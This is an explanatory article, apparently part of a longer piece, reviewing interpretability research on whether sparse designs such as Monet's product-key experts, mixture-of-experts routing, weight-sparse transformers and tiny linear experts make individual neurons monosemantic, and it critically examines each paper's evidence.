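Autoencoders also eased two of the worries that had made decomposition look unattractive in 2022. One was that nobody knew how many features to look for. Bricken and colleagues found that larger autoencoders split broad features into narrower ones, so that one feature for base64 text, for example, became three. A smaller autoencoder can therefore still give a useful summary, so the exact number matters less. The other worry was the size of the engineering job. It remained large, since an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron for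 a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, but AI companies have a lot of experience with scaling problems. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Later work has partly restored the case for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features can. They accept that individual neurons tend to be harder to interpret, but note that using learned features throughout a model's training takes extra computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that methods that decompose a finished model leave complex computations out of their explanations, and returns to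 changing how the model is trained.

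## Have newer sparse designs done better?

Newer designs have produced stronger evidence than SoLU did, but none of it shows that most of their neurons have one meaning. Researchers deleted almost all of the Monet model's ability to write Python and left its ability in other programming languages nearly intact, but the Monet results are about combinations of neurons. Researchers also traced some computations in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers down to individual weights, but these models need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

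### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts replaces the usual MLP layer with many small MLPs (the experts) and a router. The router has a learned vector for each expert and scores the expert by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's residual stream. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

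Developers use the design because it lets a model have many more parameters for about the same computation.

### How Monet gets 262,144 experts into a layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, argue that ordinary mixtures have so few experts that each has to cover unrelated subjects. Their design has 262,144 experts per layer, which would take far too much memory to store separately. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, an expert has 16 hidden neurons and reads and writes vectors of 2,048 numbers, so it needs 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 weights. Storing every expert separately would therefore take about 17 billion weights per layer.

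Monet instead stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves. A bottom half has the weights that lead from the token's vector to 16 neurons, and a top half has the weights that lead from 16 neurons back to a vector. Any bottom half can join any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from only 34 million weights. Leaving out the biases, the expert made of bottom half *i* and top half *j* computes

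E*ᵢⱼ*(x) = V*ⱼ* σ(U*ᵢ* x)

where U*ᵢ* and V*ⱼ* are the weights of the two halves and σ is a ReLU followed by squaring.

The router scores bottom halves and top halves separately, and an expert's score is the product of the two. If bottom half 32 gets 0.6 and top half 49 gets 0.5, their expert gets 0.3. A router that picks two bottom halves and two top halves activates all four pairs, even if some aren't useful. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has eight routers that run in parallel and can select different experts. To save computation, each group of four layers shares one set of selections.

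Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus two small penalties. One discourages the routers from overusing some halves, and the other encourages each router to put most of its weight for each token on one bottom half and one top half.

The 512 bottom halves contain 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, which is four times the width of 2,048 and the same number as in an ordinary MLP layer of that width. Monet therefore adds ways of combining neurons without adding neurons. Each neuron belongs to 512 experts, one for every top half, so it can hardly have a single meaning if those experts all have different meanings. Park and colleagues call the experts monosemantic, but each expert is a pair of halves, and a pair can have one meaning even if neither half does. For example, if the router scores one bottom half highly for chemistry and sport, and one top half highly for chemistry and law, the pair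 gets a high score only for chemistry.

### What Monet costs

Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token) on 100 billion tokens of text each. They also tried a version of Monet that splits experts into left and right halves, each supplying eight of the 16 neurons and half of the output. At the largest size, this version averaged 0.511 on eight sets of questions, compared with 0.503 for the bottom-and-top version and 0.520 for a slightly smaller dense model (3.8 billion parameters, compared with Monet's 4.1 billion). When the prompt included five worked examples, the left-and-right version scored 0.550 and the dense model 0.567. The dense model's advantage was small, but it had the higher average at all three sizes they tried.

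Monet also lacks the main advantage of a mixture of experts, which is saving computation. It computes all 8,192 neurons for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero. Including the routing, the 1.4-billion-parameter model uses about 8% more computation than its dense counterpart. An ordinary mixture of experts may therefore be the more demanding comparison. OLMoE, which uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters on each token, averaged 0.502 after 100 billion training tokens, against 0.478 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet. The two models were trained on different text, so this comparison is rough.

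### Deleting what a model knows

The best evidence for Monet comes from deleting experts. Park and colleagues trained a version on code and assigned an expert to a programming language if its routing score for that language was at least twice its score for any other. They then deleted the Python experts, about 3.6% of the total. The share of Python problems that the model could solve within 100 attempts fell from 31.6% to 1.1%. For five other languages, the share fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

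The model may have lost its tendency to write Python more than its ability to solve the problems. When asked for a Python function that returns the length of a string, it wrote a C-style main function. The separation was also less clean for some languages. Deleting the JavaScript experts, 11% of the total, lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points.

A similar test used multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. This table gives the average change in percentage points over the 14 deletions:

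| Model | What the researchers deleted | Change in the target subject | Change in the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | Experts specialised in the subject | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense model, 1.3 billion | Neurons specialised in the subject | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Experts most often the most active on the subject | −4.9 | −2.2 |

Monet's deletions were much more selective, but the model had little knowledge to delete. Before any deletion, it answered 25% to 48% of questions correctly, depending on the subject, and guessing gets 25%. Some of the tests were also small, so the 4.1-point drop in engineering amounts to six questions.

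To reduce toxic language, the researchers deleted every expert whose routing score correlated with the toxicity of the text above a set threshold. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Deleting 4.1% of experts cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 93% to 77%, with no change in the average benchmark score. Deleting 14.4% cut it to 56% but lowered the benchmark score from 0.478 to 0.467. The correlations were weak, and the deletions probably removed some harmless material too. For example, one expert with a relatively high correlation responds mainly to words like "diseases" and "infections" in health advice.

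### Are Monet's experts really monosemantic?

Deleting tens of thousands of experts together shows that they separate by subject as a group, but not that each one has a single meaning. An expert that responded to several unrelated things in Python code would pass the same test.

For individual experts, the paper gives hand-picked examples. One expert responds to the names of US states, another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and a third to "Bay" in "Bay Area". The paper does not measure how many of the 262,144 experts are this clear, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is still to be done. Some of their examples look polysemantic. An expert listed under biology responds to "tort" in "tortoise", "tortured" and "tortilla", and one listed under "idiot" also responds to "idolatrous".

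The paper's comparison with sparse autoencoders is doubtful. The researchers used autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 model and reported that suppressing features damaged performance in every subject. But the model lost 3.9 points on average when they replaced its activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, before they suppressed any features. Suppressing a subject's features then lowered its score by only another 0.3 points on average. The test confirms that imperfect reconstruction lowers scores, but it provides little evidence about whether autoencoder features could separate subjects as well as Monet's experts do.

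Experts that are active together may also encode meanings that neither has alone. A reader raises this problem in the comments on *Interpretable by Construction*, a blog post about a design that builds on Monet. For example, one unit might be active alone for "dog", another alone for "cat", and both together for "bird", so that two units carry three meanings. Cross-entropy loss can reward such codes, much as it rewarded shared neurons in Anthropic's counterexample. Monet activates several experts at once and trains on that loss, so the problem could well affect it. Park and colleagues examined experts one at a time or in subject groups, which would not reveal it.

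The post proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. That would be a useful start, but it could raise false alarms, since experts for chemistry and medicine would often be active together even if each had only one meaning.

### Does routing make neurons less polysemantic?

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) builds on earlier observations that mixtures of experts tend to be more monosemantic than dense models. The router in its design, MoE-X, favors experts whose activations are easier to interpret, whereas an ordinary router selects experts only for performance. The experts are wide and use ReLUs, so unlike Monet, the design is meant to improve the neurons inside each expert.

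Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the underlying idea in toy models that had to compress and recover 100 features. A dense model had 20 hidden dimensions. The mixtures divided the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used four or five dimensions on each input. Mixtures with more experts had less superposition, storing fewer features per dimension. The dense model had the lowest loss at every level of feature rarity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

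The study uses "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", and states that it did not try to align features with neurons. It could hardly have measured alignment, because the experts' hidden layers have no nonlinear function to make the direction of a neuron special. It also describes a mixture that would need no superposition, with a dedicated expert for every possible set of active features. This would work in theory, but if five of the 100 features could be active at once, it would take 75 million experts.

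Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence from real language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They compared experts with dense MLP layers in 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of a few neurons, and then from just one. The classifiers worked better on experts than on dense layers, and the gap was largest with one neuron. They even worked better on OLMoE than on a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters on each token. Neurons in Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts on each token, matched single concepts less clearly than those in a model that activates about 6%.

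The comparison favours experts in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also reported the best result for each concept from any layer or expert. A mixture with 48 layers of 128 experts gives 6,144 chances to find a good neuron, whereas a dense model of the same depth gives 48, although its layers are larger.

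The test also measures whether a concept has a neuron that detects it, which doesn't quite establish that the neuron detects only that concept. For example, a neuron that detects closing brackets could also respond to something that rarely appears in the comparison text. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are fully monosemantic.

They also had a language model write a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. A second language model used each description to predict which passages the expert was active on. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Predicting that the expert was active on every passage would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it may seem.

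Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about whole experts. They studied six mixture-of-experts models and argue that a single expert receives unrelated tokens, while the sequence of experts a token visits from layer to layer has one meaning. In one model, colons took different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. In another, the English and Chinese words for "overseas" shared a path.

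That second model has 32 experts per layer, and the researchers followed the highest-scoring expert through nine layers. This allows 35 trillion paths for the 10 million tokens they examined, so tokens that share a path have to be very similar in some respect. The more informative result is that they are similar in meaning. When the researchers grouped tokens by the part of the residual stream that the router can read, a sample of ten tokens from a group contained 4.3 different tokens on average. When they used the part that the router cannot read, it contained 1.1, so those groups mostly repeated a single token. An automated check found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in both cases.

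The two 2026 papers disagree about whole experts but not about neurons, because Ye and colleagues did not look inside the experts. They may disagree partly because they counted different things. Ye and colleagues looked at which tokens the router sends to an expert. Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions on the tokens where the expert changes the residual stream most, and they point out that an expert can receive a token and do almost nothing with it. An expert could therefore receive many kinds of token but have a large effect on only one kind.

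If paths are the right unit, single meanings belong to combinations of parts, as they do in Monet's pairs. A complete list of features would then be harder to compile, because there are far more possible combinations than parts.

### Making the weights sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Jermyn and colleagues had found that removing connections at random hurt their toy models, but in OpenAI's models, training determined which connections remained.

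To measure the effect, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines which mark the model writes.

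The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This is an advance because a weight between two polysemantic neurons in a dense model mixes many connections.

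Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The OpenAI researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some polysemanticity also remains. Not every neuron in the quotation-mark circuit has one meaning across all the training text, and in harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things.

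### Cheaper sparsity

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a sparse design that improves performance. Each expert is a single linear neuron, and the router picks eight at a time from a very large pool. The largest models use less than 0.1% of the expert layers' parameters on each token. With the same training compute, they had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models with dense layers or ordinary experts. Adding a ReLU to each neuron raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

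Once the router has chosen the neurons, the layer is a simple linear map. This removes much of the difficulty that an MLP layer's nonlinearity normally creates, although researchers still have to explain the router's choices. The design is also close to the case Elhage and colleagues imagined, in which idle neurons use almost no compute.

It is too early to say whether this design makes neurons monosemantic. Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and looked at which sets of neurons were active together. The sets for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the sets for one name resembled those for other names. This is again evidence that combinations of neurons are meaningful, but it doesn't show that single neurons have one meaning. The performance tests were also small. Training the largest Monet model took about 400 times as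 much computation as the largest training run in these tests, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

### Ordinary neurons as the comparison

Redesigning a network is worthwhile only if it gives researchers something they can't get from an ordinary one. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features, which makes such an advantage harder to show. A neuron can respond to many unrelated things across all text and still have one clear role in a particular task, so a circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic.

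This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that weight-sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller than those in dense models, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features, not with the neurons of a redesigned model. But it means small circuits are weak evidence for monosemantic neurons.
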